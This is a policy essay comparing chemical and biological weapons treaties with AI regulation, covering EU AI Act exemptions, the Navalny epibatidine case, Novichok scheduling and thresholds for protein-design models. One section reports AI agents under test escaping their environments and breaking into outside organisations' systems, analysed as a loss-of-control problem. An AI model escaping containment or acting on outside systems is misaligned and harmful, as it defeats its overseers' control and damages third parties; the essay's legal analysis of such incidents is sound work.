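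The EU AI Act excludes AI systems insofar as anyone markets or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (quoted in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*). The exclusion applies whether the user is an army or a private contractor. It depends on the use, so if a company sells the same image-recognition system to a hospital and an army, the act covers only the hospital's use. Recital 24, an explanatory passage that DATUREX reproduces, confirms that the act does not cover a civilian system when it is put to military use. The exclusion mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models, so a developer whose model is on the EU market keeps its duties for the model even if its customers include armies.

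The act treats policing more strictly. It forbids police to use real-time facial recognition in public places, except for listed aims such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing an imminent threat to life. A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand. In an emergency officers may start first, but they must apply within 24 hours, and must stop and delete the data if approval is refused. Campaigners who wanted a complete ban consider even these exceptions too wide. The exceptions are still far tighter than Article II(9)(d) of the CWC, which names only a general purpose, law enforcement, and leaves each government to judge its own police.

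### The research exemption and the agents that got out

In 2026, AI agents that several leading companies were testing left their test environments and entered the systems of outside organisations. The European Commission, which has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August, began to look into OpenAI and Anthropic, as Euronews first reported in October (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies had already handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open before the end of the month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes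 loom*, 2026).

The companies' best defence is Article 2(8), which exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service. Some lawyers think this exempts the tests, but the Commission disagrees. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) reports the Commission's view that a provider's duty to reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, lasts from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. It also reports that OpenAI failed to submit a report the act required on an earlier test incident. The act could require such a report only if it covers at least some testing.

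The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The act defines such testing as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. The companies testing the agents meant to run a simulation, so on a literal reading, an agent that escaped and broke into a real company was not undergoing real-world testing. The developers with the poorest containment would then keep the exemption because they had not meant to lose control. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, raised a similar problem with Soares. EU product liability law lets a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will, and Gori asks whether "I didn't want this to happen" should be enough for AI.

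The legal position also depends on which model escaped. If the agent ran on a model already on sale in the EU, the exclusion for work before market release doesn't apply. The harder case is a model the company never meant to sell. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, which found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in one of the incidents.

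*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) makes the most careful argument that the act covers models used only inside the company that developed them. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The act covers systems that a provider puts into service, which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Under Recital 97, a model also counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model that a company's engineers use every day would therefore be covered, even if no customer uses it.

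The weak point is the phrase "in the Union". A company that uses its model only in California doesn't put it into service in Europe. The act also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the Union, but "used" is a poor description of an agent breaking into a European server.

Article 2(6) of the act exempts systems and models, even those in service, that were built and deployed specifically for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The act doesn't define scientific research. Pistillo borrows the distinction between scientific research and work on products from REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which also treats scientific research more leniently. Under REACH, research is scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. Scaling up a factory process counts as product research.

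Applied to AI, this test would exempt a small model that researchers train to deceive so they can study deception, but not a large model that a company uses to build its next one. The phrase "controlled conditions" is also useful in the present dispute, because an agent's entry into someone else's network is evidence that the conditions were not controlled.

A company could answer that EU data protection law counts privately funded work and technological development as scientific research. A narrow reading of "scientific research" would also burden academics. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns those inside and outside the EU that they must meet the same rules as Meta or Google where the research exceptions don't protect them.

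On the present text, the Commission has a good case over models already on the European market and a poor one over models that a company uses only in-house and abroad. Other drafters have avoided the problem. The research exemption in the Council of Europe's convention doesn't cover testing that could interfere with the rights the convention protects. That exception depends on what a test could do, not on whether the developer wanted an escape. California's SB 53 covers in-house models by requiring large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using them internally.

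### Would powerful states join without exemptions?

The usual argument for a security exemption is that the United States and China would refuse to sign without one. The history of the CWC partly supports this, since the United States accepted the treaty only after winning a compromise on riot control agents. The exclusions in the European texts are weaker evidence than they seem. The Council of Europe's founding statute puts national defence outside its remit, and the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so neither body could have fully regulated these subjects even if its negotiators had wanted to.

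Powerful states have also signed treaties that bind their armed forces and little else. The BWC has no exemption for national security, and American and Soviet leaders agreed to limit their own nuclear tests and missiles. States have accepted such limits when they saw little use in the weapon, or when the limit bound the other side equally and they could check compliance. Neither condition holds for advanced AI today, because powerful states want it and inspectors have far less practice at counting training runs than missile silos.

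If military laboratories may do what companies may not, governments will move the work into military laboratories, and each will assume that the other has done so. This would leave a gap in a treaty against a specific abuse, such as mass surveillance, but it would defeat the purpose of a treaty against loss of control, because a system that escapes from a defence ministry is as dangerous as one that escapes from a company. Scher and colleagues want a treaty of the second kind, so their limit on unmonitored chips also covers military data centres. A broad exemption would make such a treaty easier to sign but give each side little reason to comply with it.

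### Writing a narrow exemption

The CWC contains a better model than Article II(9)(d). Its rules for Schedule 1 chemicals permit only a closed list of purposes, with no open-ended "including", and back that list with a national cap on quantities and with inspections. Protection against chemical attack is on the list, so a state can test gas masks against sarin, and other states have a way to notice if it is doing something else.

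Protecting military secrets doesn't require a full exemption. When CWC inspectors visit a sensitive site, the host may cover equipment and put papers away, provided it makes every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. An AI treaty could likewise apply its limits to defence laboratories but let them withhold sensitive details. Inspectors might count the chips and measure the power supply without seeing the model or its training data. This would work for a limit on computation, but not for a rule about how armies use AI, such as the requirements for human control that states are discussing for autonomous weapons, because inspecting hardware doesn't show how an army uses AI in battle.

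For research, the lesson of the EU dispute is to make the exemption end on a fact rather than an intention. A clause might read:

> Research and testing are exempt while the system runs on declared premises without access to outside networks. The exemption ends when the system acts on anything outside those premises, whether or not the developer intended it. The developer shall report any such event within three days.

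Under this wording, a company whose agent broke out could not rely on its good intentions, and a company that had connected the test to the internet by mistake would never have had the exemption. The duty to report would apply even if the company disputed everything else. The clause would be hard on a university group that studies how agents browse the web, since its work needs an outside connection. A cap on scale, like the one-tonne limit in REACH, could help by letting small models keep a wider exemption while models above a compute threshold had only this one. But small models can also break into networks, so the wider exemption would still need the duty to report.

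## Double coverage: when two regimes claim the same thing

An exemption takes something out of a treaty that would otherwise cover it, whereas the BWC and the CWC each cover toxins in full. In practice, how much protection this double coverage gives depends a lot on which treaty's officials take up a case and whether they can do anything with it.

### How toxins came under both treaties

The overlap began on 25 November 1969, when President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work on them to defence. On chemical weapons, he promised only that the United States would not be the first to use lethal or incapacitating ones. His announcement did not mention toxins, which the US Army had been making. The army could keep its stock if toxins counted as chemical weapons, but had to destroy it if they counted as biological weapons.

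Toxins could reasonably be classed as chemical or biological weapons, because they behave like chemicals but the army obtained its own by growing the organisms that produce them. Officials considered keeping all toxins, giving up all of them, or giving up only those that came from living things and keeping the option of synthetic ones. Under the last plan, the same molecule would have been allowed or forbidden depending on how it was made.

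On 14 February 1970 Nixon gave up all toxins, however produced. The White House explained that a factory making toxins in quantity would look much like one making germs, so other countries could not have told whether the United States was keeping its November promise. In 1975 a Senate committee found that CIA staff had kept about 11 grams of saxitoxin despite the order.

Britain proposed a treaty against germ weapons in 1969 and added toxins to its draft in 1970. Toxins stayed in the final text of the BWC. A chemical weapons treaty was still more than twenty years away, so if the negotiators had left toxins for it, states could have gone on stockpiling them in the meantime.

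The negotiators of the CWC included toxins even though the BWC already banned them. They defined toxic chemicals by their effects, whatever their origin, and put ricin and saxitoxin on Schedule 1. Article XIII, a single sentence, provides that nothing in the CWC limits or detracts from a state's obligations under the BWC or the 1925 Geneva Protocol against chemical and bacteriological warfare. It doesn't settle who should act when more than one treaty applies.

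### Robinson's warning

Julian Perry Robinson, the British arms control specialist who drafted the criminal-law convention with Meselson, thought the overlap was doing harm. In a 2008 passage that Crowley and Dando quote, he wrote that it seemed to have let people working on one treaty "relinquish responsibility" for anything the other also covered. He thought the overlap risked becoming "a gulf into which things disappear", and that this was already happening to toxins.

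This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. An OPCW official with a fixed budget and thousands of chemical plants to choose from can assume that toxins are mainly the BWC's responsibility, while a diplomat at a BWC meeting can assume that the CWC's inspectors are dealing with them.

Routine inspection fits this account, because the CWC's inspectors look for only two toxins and the BWC has no inspectors. But it also fits a simpler explanation, that governments didn't want inspectors in their drug factories and would have kept them out whether one treaty or two covered toxins. Cases in which someone alleged a toxin weapon are a better test.

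### Syria's ricin

Syria declared its ricin plant only in 2014, under questioning. It claimed that it had made the ricin for medicine and had disposed of all of it before the CWC took effect for Syria. The OPCW therefore verified the destruction of the plant but nothing about the ricin.

Robinson's explanation doesn't fit this case well, because the OPCW's staff did pursue the toxin and could hardly have left it to the BWC, which Syria had signed but not ratified.

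The problem came from the CWC's own rules. Article III requires a new member to declare any chemical weapons factory it has had since 1 January 1946, but for stocks it mainly asks what the country holds when it joins. So Syria had to declare the plant, even if nothing was left in it, but not ricin that no longer existed. Crowley and Dando point out that if Syria had still held the ricin, it would have had to declare every location and quantity, and inspectors would have visited the sites and verified the destruction. A government can therefore get rid of an embarrassing stock before joining, leaving outsiders with only its word for how much there was and what it was for.

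Some answers may still come, because the new authorities let the OPCW back into Syria after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. In January 2026 they handed over 34 boxes of documents, more than 50,000 pages. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), from March, reports 26 issues with Syria's declarations since 2014, of which only 7 had been settled, and more than 100 sites that may have been involved in the weapons programme. In June Syria amended its declaration to add facilities, munitions and storage sites, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. Nineteen issues were still open at the end of that month.

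Even a cooperative government can lose evidence. In January 2026 an OPCW team went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might have counted as chemical weapons. The OPCW had advised Syria to leave them in place, but someone had removed them on 24 December. Syrian officials reported that a scrapyard had destroyed them.

AI models are easier to get rid of than gas cylinders, since a company can delete a model in seconds. If an AI agreement required developers to declare only the models they held on the day their country joined, they could do what Syria claims to have done. It would be better to copy the CWC's rule for factories. A new member would declare every training run above a certain size since a fixed date, whether or not the resulting model still existed, and developers would have to keep the logs.

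### A frog toxin goes to The Hague

Navalny, the best-known opponent of President Vladimir Putin, died in an Arctic prison colony on 16 February 2024. The Russian authorities attributed his death to natural causes. On 14 February 2026, five European governments announced that their national laboratories had found epibatidine in samples from his body (Government of Sweden, *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands*, 2026). Epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs, does not occur naturally in Russia. The five governments concluded that poisoning was highly likely to have killed him and that Russia had the means, motive and opportunity.

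The five states that accused Russia of poisoning Alexei Navalny said it had broken both conventions, but they wrote only to the OPCW. The legal scholar Barry de Vries explains the choice in the Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026). Under the BWC, the five could have asked Russia for consultations, which are voluntary, or complained to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Russia had itself complained to the Council about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council had rejected the complaint. The CWC has deadlines for answering questions, investigations of alleged use, inspections that one state can demand of another, and penalties that include suspending a state's membership rights.

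Russia denied the killing and also denied that the OPCW could discuss it. On 17 February its ambassador to the organisation, Vladimir Tarabrin, argued that the BWC governs such toxins and that they therefore "cannot be a subject of discussion within the OPCW", according to Meduza's *Russia formally rejects Navalny poisoning allegations*. If Tarabrin was right, the accusation could be taken only to the BWC, which has no inspectors. He was arguing that the law required the result Robinson had warned of.

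The argument is weak because two toxins have been on the CWC's strictest schedule since before Russia ratified that convention, and neither convention has exclusive authority over toxins. On 2 March the OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, replied to the five governments that any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people through its toxicity counts as a chemical weapon, whether the chemical came from an animal or a laboratory. He repeated this eight days later to the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing body of 41 states, and added that the BWC could also deal with the case.

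Less helpfully, Arias also told the Council that epibatidine is a toxic chemical if a laboratory makes it and a "biotoxin" if it comes from the frog. Nixon's officials had considered dividing toxins in the same way. The remark didn't change Arias's conclusion, but anyone who took it literally could argue that synthetic epibatidine falls outside the BWC, even though the BWC covers toxins however they are made. De Vries thinks a laboratory probably made the poison.

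### What followed

In early March the five governments used Article IX(4) of the CWC, which lets a member ask the Executive Council to obtain an explanation from another member. The accused state has ten days to answer. The OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026) records that the Director-General's office forwarded the request in a note dated 5 March and that Russia replied on 13 March. The BWC has no procedure that could have forced a reply within those eight days.

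A prompt reply may not be informative. In 2021, 45 states asked Russia four questions about the earlier attempt to kill Navalny with the nerve agent Novichok. Russia replied then too, but the United Kingdom (2021) complained that the response did not try to address any of the questions.

At the Council's March session, the German delegate argued that Russia must have a second undeclared chemical weapons programme besides Novichok (Korczynski, 2026, *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*). The Czech Republic (2026) supported the request and saw no plausible harmless reason for the toxin to have been there. The British ambassador thanked Arias for confirming that the CWC applied and insisted that Russia answer the questions in full (Rampling, *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*).

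The EU sanctioned six Russians on 3 July, according to Eunews' *The EU Council imposes sanctions on six people involved in Navalny’s poisoning* (2026). Three days later Britain sanctioned seven people and two institutes over epibatidine and Novichok together, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The EU acted under its existing chemical weapons sanctions regime, so it did not have to decide which convention covers epibatidine, a frog toxin.

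The evidence against the six is largely published research. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision amending Decision (CFSP) 2018/1544* (2026) lists five of them for work on making epibatidine, four at one military-linked research centre and one, a colonel, at a military academy. The sixth is a chemical analyst who wrote two papers on epibatidine's clinical applications and testing. From this the EU Council infers that all six were developing a chemical weapon. But Arias had told the Executive Council that laboratories have made epibatidine since the 1990s in the search for new painkillers, and gave it up because the right dose was too hard to control. For the analyst especially, the inference depends much more on where she worked and how Navalny died than on her papers. Proving purpose has long been difficult, and a second treaty does not make it easier.

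The OPCW's powers are also limited, because its staff have a mandate to name the perpetrators of chemical attacks only in Syria. For attacks elsewhere, member states would have to create a mandate case by case, as Arias reminded the Council. Tarabrin had argued in October 2025 that even this goes beyond the convention (see TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025)). So an international body could confirm what killed Navalny without having the authority to decide who did it.

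At the OPCW's annual conference, held from 23 to 27 November 2026, Russia's deputy representative, Azar Dzhioev, complained that countries kept accusing Russia as though everything were already proven, without evidence or even a plausible explanation. In the account on the Russian news site Life.ru, *Россия обвинила ряд стран в фальсификации фактов в ОЗХО* (2026), he disputed the facts and did not return to the argument about which treaty applies. Russia may have dropped that argument, or he may just have been answering several accusations at once, including those about tear gas in Ukraine.

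Russia also failed to win a seat on the Executive Council for the fourth time in a row. It got 46 votes and lost to Poland and Estonia, according to *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026) from the Ukrainian news agency УНН. Dallafior announced that the OPCW would suspend part of its operations from 1 December because members owed it €20 million, almost a quarter of its yearly budget.

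The overlap did more good than harm here. Without it, Russia could have blocked every procedure open to the five governments with laboratory results. Instead, they got a reply on the record, and the head of the organisation ruled in their favour on coverage. The overlap also led to an argument over jurisdiction, but this did little harm because the CWC's definition is so plain. The same argument would do far more harm under an AI agreement, whose definitions would be new to every government.

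### AI models that work with proteins and genes

Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid in its chain. Developers can therefore train a model on millions of natural proteins, much as they train a chatbot on text, and then use it to design proteins that no organism makes. ESM3, which the American company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, designed a new glowing protein very different from the known ones. Other models do the same with DNA. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used one to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked. These tools help people develop medicines, but they could also help someone develop a toxin.

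Suppose an army uses an AI model to design a new protein as a poison. The CWC covers the poison because of its effect. The BWC covers it too, even though the protein doesn't exist in nature, because the treaty's review conferences have agreed that it includes artificially created toxins. Both conventions also ban developing such weapons, so the army may be in breach before anyone has made the poison. If the model is large enough, an AI agreement would also cover its training.

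Suppose a start-up trains the same model to design medicines and publishes the weights. Neither convention covers the model itself, because it is neither toxic nor a weapon. Both conventions also forbid states to help others get these weapons, though the BWC's ban covers only help to states and international organisations, while the CWC's covers help to "anyone". But a company that publishes a drug-research tool without meaning to help any particular weapon-maker would probably not be assisting under either convention. Only an AI agreement could regulate the release. So the regimes overlap most where the intent is hostile and the law is already clear, rather than in cases like this one, where a careful rule might prevent harm.

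General thresholds for AI training will mostly miss these models, because biological models are small. ESM3 is one of the larger ones, at about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP:

| Rule | Threshold | Where ESM3 stands |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order, models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²³ FLOP | About 11 times over |
| Scher draft, ban on new training runs | 10²⁴ FLOP | 7% over |
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | About a ninth of the way |
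| 2023 US order, all other models; California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | About a hundredth of the way |

The EU's figure probably doesn't apply here, because it covers only general-purpose models and a model that handles only proteins is unlikely to be one. The Scher draft would cover ESM3 more or less by accident, since its limit is meant to prevent superintelligence and a protein model is not an obvious step towards that. The agency might well grant an exception for medical work. Robinson's warning applies to the official deciding on that exception, who would be thinking about runaway AI and might never ask about toxins.

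### The lower threshold for biological data

The 10²³ FLOP threshold in Biden's revoked order was the first specific to biological models. It applied to models trained on "primarily biological sequence data" and lasted about fifteen months.

The threshold was a compromise, and it worked poorly for models on either side of it. AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure program behind part of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, which 16 H100s could do in a little over two days. Many design tools take that much compute or less. The government also learned little from the reporting of ESM3 about whether anyone could misuse it.

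The word "primarily" also caused trouble. It was unclear whether a model trained half on DNA and half on scientific papers qualified. A large chatbot trained on every biology textbook did not qualify, because textbooks are not sequences, even though it could help a beginner more than a specialist tool that only an expert can operate. A chatbot can also run the specialist tool for a user, and the resulting system contains two models under two thresholds, with no rule for the combination.

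The lower figure did not apply to chemistry either. In 2022 scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that a drug-discovery model had proposed 40,000 possibly toxic molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. They made none of them. The model was far too small to reach any threshold, and it had learned from chemical structures, not biological sequences. Epibatidine comes from a frog, but it falls on the chemical side of this line because it is a small molecule that no gene encodes directly. Drafters who give biology a special rule and leave out chemistry are recreating a division between the two fields, although toxins have always belonged to both.

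After revoking the order, the Trump administration concentrated on a later step, when someone turns a design into a physical thing. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA can check purchases against known dangerous sequences and find out who the customer is. An executive order Trump signed in May 2025 told officials to revise the government's framework for this screening. His AI Action Plan, published that July, would require institutions with federal research money to buy only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and would have suppliers share information about suspicious buyers. Neither document sets a computation threshold for biological models, nor do the state laws in California and New York.

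A great advantage of screening is that it works regardless of how big the model was, or whether the customer used one. It puts the check at a point that a few companies control, as TSMC controls advanced chips. Like any check against a list, it can miss a newly designed protein that resembles nothing on the list, and it can't catch poisons that chemists make without DNA. The plan's main requirement also binds only those who take federal money.

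Most developers of biological models add no safeguards of their own; a survey that Epoch AI published in January 2025 found them in only 3% of 375 models. The case for leaving these models unregulated is that nearly all their users do legitimate research and that many of the models come from universities, which would find even a light reporting duty a nuisance. Training data might be a better trigger for coverage than size. A model trained on the sequences of dangerous human viruses or known toxins would be covered whatever its size, while one trained on plant enzymes would be exempt. Someone would have to keep the list of sensitive data up to date, which is the same problem as with the schedules, though in a smaller field.

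### Conflict clauses

A conflict clause settles what happens when two treaties apply to the same thing. The simplest kind, like the CWC's Article XIII, preserves the older obligations. A state can obey two bans on the same poison, so this kind of clause is enough to make both binding. Article XIII left room for Tarabrin's argument because it protects duties under the BWC without confirming that the OPCW may act when the BWC also applies.

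The 1989 Basel Convention on trade in hazardous waste instead excludes radioactive waste, but only if that waste is subject to other international controls because it is radioactive. If no such controls exist, Basel applies. Had the CWC contained a similar clause for toxins, the five governments could have answered that the BWC has no means of control, so the clause excluded no toxins from the CWC.

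For an AI agreement, preserving both sets of duties is the safer choice. A clause might read:

> Nothing in this agreement reduces a party's duty not to develop, acquire or use weapons banned by the Biological Weapons Convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention. The bodies of this agreement may deal with a matter even if it also falls under either convention.

Both conventions contain promises as well as bans. Article X of the BWC commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful purposes, and Article XI of the CWC contains similar language for chemistry. If an AI agreement stopped a company from publishing a protein model, a developing country could object that it was losing what Article X had promised. A government could not always satisfy both the AI agreement and the BWC.

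When two treaties conflict, Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties normally lets the later one prevail between states that have joined both. But if the later treaty declares itself subject to the earlier one, or not to be read as incompatible with it, the earlier one prevails. A drafter who copied a phrase about respecting the BWC in full might therefore give the BWC's Article X, on access to technology, priority over the new agreement's limits on biological models. Some states that care about that access would ask for the phrase.

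### Who takes the lead, and who gets told

Even when the law is settled, someone has to start the investigation. In August 2013, when rockets carrying sarin hit the Damascus suburb of Ghouta, Syria had not yet joined the CWC. The UN Secretary-General led the investigation under a procedure that dates from the 1980s, and the OPCW and the World Health Organization lent experts. That worked because one office was clearly in charge and the others had defined jobs. The procedure covers biological and toxin weapons as well as chemical ones, so nobody has to decide what kind of poison was used before investigating. But it was designed for breaches of the rules of war, and would be an awkward fit for a killing in a prison.

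Dividing the work by type of evidence is the obvious approach for AI, but it leaves a gap for biological agents. The AI body would examine weights, training data and computer logs, and the OPCW would examine substances, but the BWC has no equivalent body to examine germs. Its support unit in Geneva has a few staff, who organise meetings and collect declarations. They have no power to investigate, so a rule sending every biological matter to the BWC would leave those matters uninvestigated.

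It would be safer for the body that receives a case to keep it by default until another body accepts it in writing. Officials could still pass on work that others can do better, but they could no longer assume that others were doing it. Accusers would choose the forum that suited them, as the five governments did, but that seems acceptable when the alternative forum can't investigate.

Sharing findings between the two regimes is difficult when the findings themselves are dangerous. When Arias received letters about Navalny, he put them on a platform open to all CWC members, which helped make the dispute a matter of record. An AI body that had found a model able to design potent toxins could not share its test results that way, since they might include the designs. It could pass on the model's name, the type of danger and whether the weights were public, and let one or two cleared specialists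 at the OPCW see the rest. The CWC already has an annex on confidential information that limits who may see what, though it was written mostly to protect companies' trade secrets.

The OPCW has begun to build its own expertise on AI. In December 2024 Arias set up a temporary working group on AI, and by March 2026 it had written a report that covered automated laboratories and the prediction of molecules' properties, among other topics. At the OPCW's November 2025 conference, two non-governmental organisations asked for the CWC to deal with threats from AI (Kiyaei and Roul (2025), in *NGO Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons*). If there is an AI agreement, the OPCW will already have a claim to part of the subject, so the OPCW and the body running that agreement will need to settle early what each must report to the other.

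The overlap would mean extra paperwork for companies. A drug maker with its own protein model might have to declare its factory to one agency and the model to another, each with its own definition of the product. Sending a single form to both agencies would save the company trouble and let each agency see what the other had been told, which Robinson's officials could not do.

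## Who settles borderline cases and moves the boundary

In 2026 the OPCW's Director-General took sixteen days to confirm that a frog toxin falls under the CWC. Adding the Novichok nerve agents to the CWC's schedules took 600 days from the first formal proposal. The Director-General was telling five governments how he read the existing text, and Russia could go on disagreeing, but a new schedule entry binds every party, even one that voted against it. An AI agreement would need both kinds of decision, and probably more often than the CWC does, because AI changes quickly.

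### Two ways to amend the CWC

Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party may propose a change. Changing the main text, including the definition of a chemical weapon, takes a special conference, which meets only if at least a third of the parties (65 of 193) support the idea within 30 days. A majority of all parties (at least 97) must then vote for the amendment, and none may vote against it. Once every state that voted for it has ratified it, the amendment binds all parties, including those that abstained or did not attend. Broad support slows the process down, because each additional vote in favour adds a required ratification. The parties have never amended the main text.

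The annexes, which contain the schedules and the inspection rules, can change by a simpler route if the matter is administrative or technical. All changes to the schedules go this way:

1. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate the proposal.
2. The Executive Council must make a recommendation within 90 days of the proposal's arrival.
3. The parties have 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation stands.
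4. If any party objects, the next annual conference decides, by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus.
5. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies the parties.

States do not have to ratify a change, and an unopposed one takes about a year. A single state can delay a change but cannot block it. The negotiators excluded a few sensitive provisions from this procedure, including the rules for inspections that one state can demand of another.

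### The Novichoks reach the schedules

Soviet scientists began developing the Novichoks in the 1970s, and Western governments knew about them by the 1990s. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) says those governments left them out of the CWC negotiations to protect their intelligence sources and to avoid publicising a new class of nerve agents. Shang and colleagues add that negotiators did not want the subject to become a sticking point. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the Soviet programme, later published chemical structures in a memoir. The OPCW's scientific advisers considered his claims in 2011 but could not verify them (Kelle, 2022, *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*).

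On 4 March 2018 a Novichok poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Dawn Sturgess, who lived in nearby Amesbury, died that July after spraying herself with the agent from a discarded perfume bottle.

In April Guatemala raised the possibility of changing the schedules, and Russia asked the Director-General to draft a change. But only a member state can propose one, and none did until October. Most of the dates below come from the decisions reprinted in the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023).

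| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of chemicals |
| 29 November 2018 | Russia proposes adding five groups |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends the joint proposal |
| 25 February 2019 | The Council votes down the Russian package |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects to the first result and Burundi to the second |
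| 27 November 2019 | The annual conference adopts the joint proposal and a shortened Russian one |
| 7 June 2020 | Both changes take effect |

One of the two families in the joint proposal included the agent used in Salisbury. Russia's package contained small subsets of the same families and one further Novichok. It also contained a group of carbamates, unrelated nerve agents that the United States had studied during the Cold War. The last group contained chemicals that some publications had described as Novichoks. The OPCW's staff judged that this last group did not meet the guidelines for Schedule 1. The Council's members could not agree on it, so the Council rejected the whole package.

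Russia then suggested merging the two proposals, but the sponsors of the joint proposal refused. In September 2019 Russia dropped the disputed group. In November the conference adopted both proposals together by consensus, according to CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019). If nobody had objected in April, the joint proposal could have taken effect in about mid-October 2019, so the dispute delayed it by roughly eight months.

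Countries also needed time to adjust their own laws. Canada had sponsored one of the proposals, and Article XV sets the same date for all parties, but the Canadian government records the changes as in force for Canada only from 5 February 2021.

### How a family entry works

Like the entry for sarin, each entry in the joint proposal covered a family of chemicals built on a common core. Each entry allowed a wide choice of attachments at four positions. Kelle cites an estimate of about 300 billion possible chemicals, not counting some kinds of variation. The matching parts of the Russian proposal covered seven chemicals.

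Russia objected that the broad families might include chemicals of fairly low toxicity. That is probably true, but it does little harm because the OPCW's scientific advisers had found no commercial use for any of the chemicals they reviewed. With a narrow entry, a weapons chemist could make a small change to a listed agent and avoid the declaration rules. The sponsors chose example chemicals that no publication had linked to Novichoks, presumably to avoid pointing to the real agents.

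A broad entry is harder for officials to apply. A chemist can compare a structure with the description, but Kelle doubts that people without that training can do so in routine work. Software could help, but someone still has to develop tools that non-chemists can use, and governments have to accept them.

Even the broad entries did not cover the Novichok that the OPCW found in samples from Navalny, who fell ill on 20 August 2020, 74 days after the changes took effect. It resembled chemicals in two of the new entries but belonged to neither. The Russian ambassador later asked why nobody had proposed adding this one too (Shulgin (2021), in *The Navalny Case*). The question was reasonable, though he asked it to argue that Western governments were hiding evidence. Costanzi and Koblentz had recommended further additions months before the poisoning. One likely reason nobody proposed this one is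 that a proposal has to describe the chemical, and the governments that knew its structure did not want to publish it.

### What the missing entries cost

The general purpose criterion made Novichoks illegal as weapons from the day the CWC came into force, so Britain could accuse Russia of breaking the treaty without relying on the schedules. An earlier listing would probably not have saved Sturgess, because a government prepared to poison people abroad was very unlikely to declare the poison.

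The delay in listing these agents hindered preparation and transparency. Until June 2020, a laboratory working with them had no duty to declare them as Schedule 1 chemicals, and inspectors had no reason to visit it because of them. The OPCW's advisers reviewed the subject in 2018 and found no verifiable data on toxicity, medical treatment or suitable protective equipment. The OPCW did not add reference data on the new chemicals to its central database, which helps laboratories identify samples, until after the listing.

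The delay may also have let evidence disappear. Russia announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the institute at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichoks originated. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that the new entries did not require states to declare a site dismantled before the entries took effect.

### What BWC review conferences have agreed

The BWC has no schedules to amend, so its parties have kept it current mainly by agreeing on what its existing words mean. They do this at review conferences, held about every five years. Diplomats call the results "additional understandings and agreements" (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2021, in *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review*).

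The most important of these understandings is about use. Article I does not mention using biological weapons, and the 1925 Geneva Protocol bans their use only in war, so it does not cover a murder in a prison. Committee text from the BWC's Seventh Review Conference in 2011 reaffirms that any use inconsistent with peaceful purposes is "effectively a violation of Article I". The five governments that accused Russia of breaking the BWC by poisoning Navalny were relying on this understanding. The 2011 text also reaffirms that Article I applies to all relevant scientific developments, and review conferences have confirmed that it covers toxins whatever their origin, including synthetic copies.

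Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives such statements their legal weight. It requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take into account later agreements between the parties about its meaning, and later practice that shows such agreement. The *Summary records of the first part of the sixty-sixth session* of the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, cover a draft conclusion that decisions of treaty conferences can produce either. BWC review conferences adopt their declarations by consensus, which gives them a stronger legal case than the OPCW's 2021 vote on CNS-acting chemicals. But consensus means only that nobody objected, so lawyers could still dispute whether the parties meant to settle a legal question.

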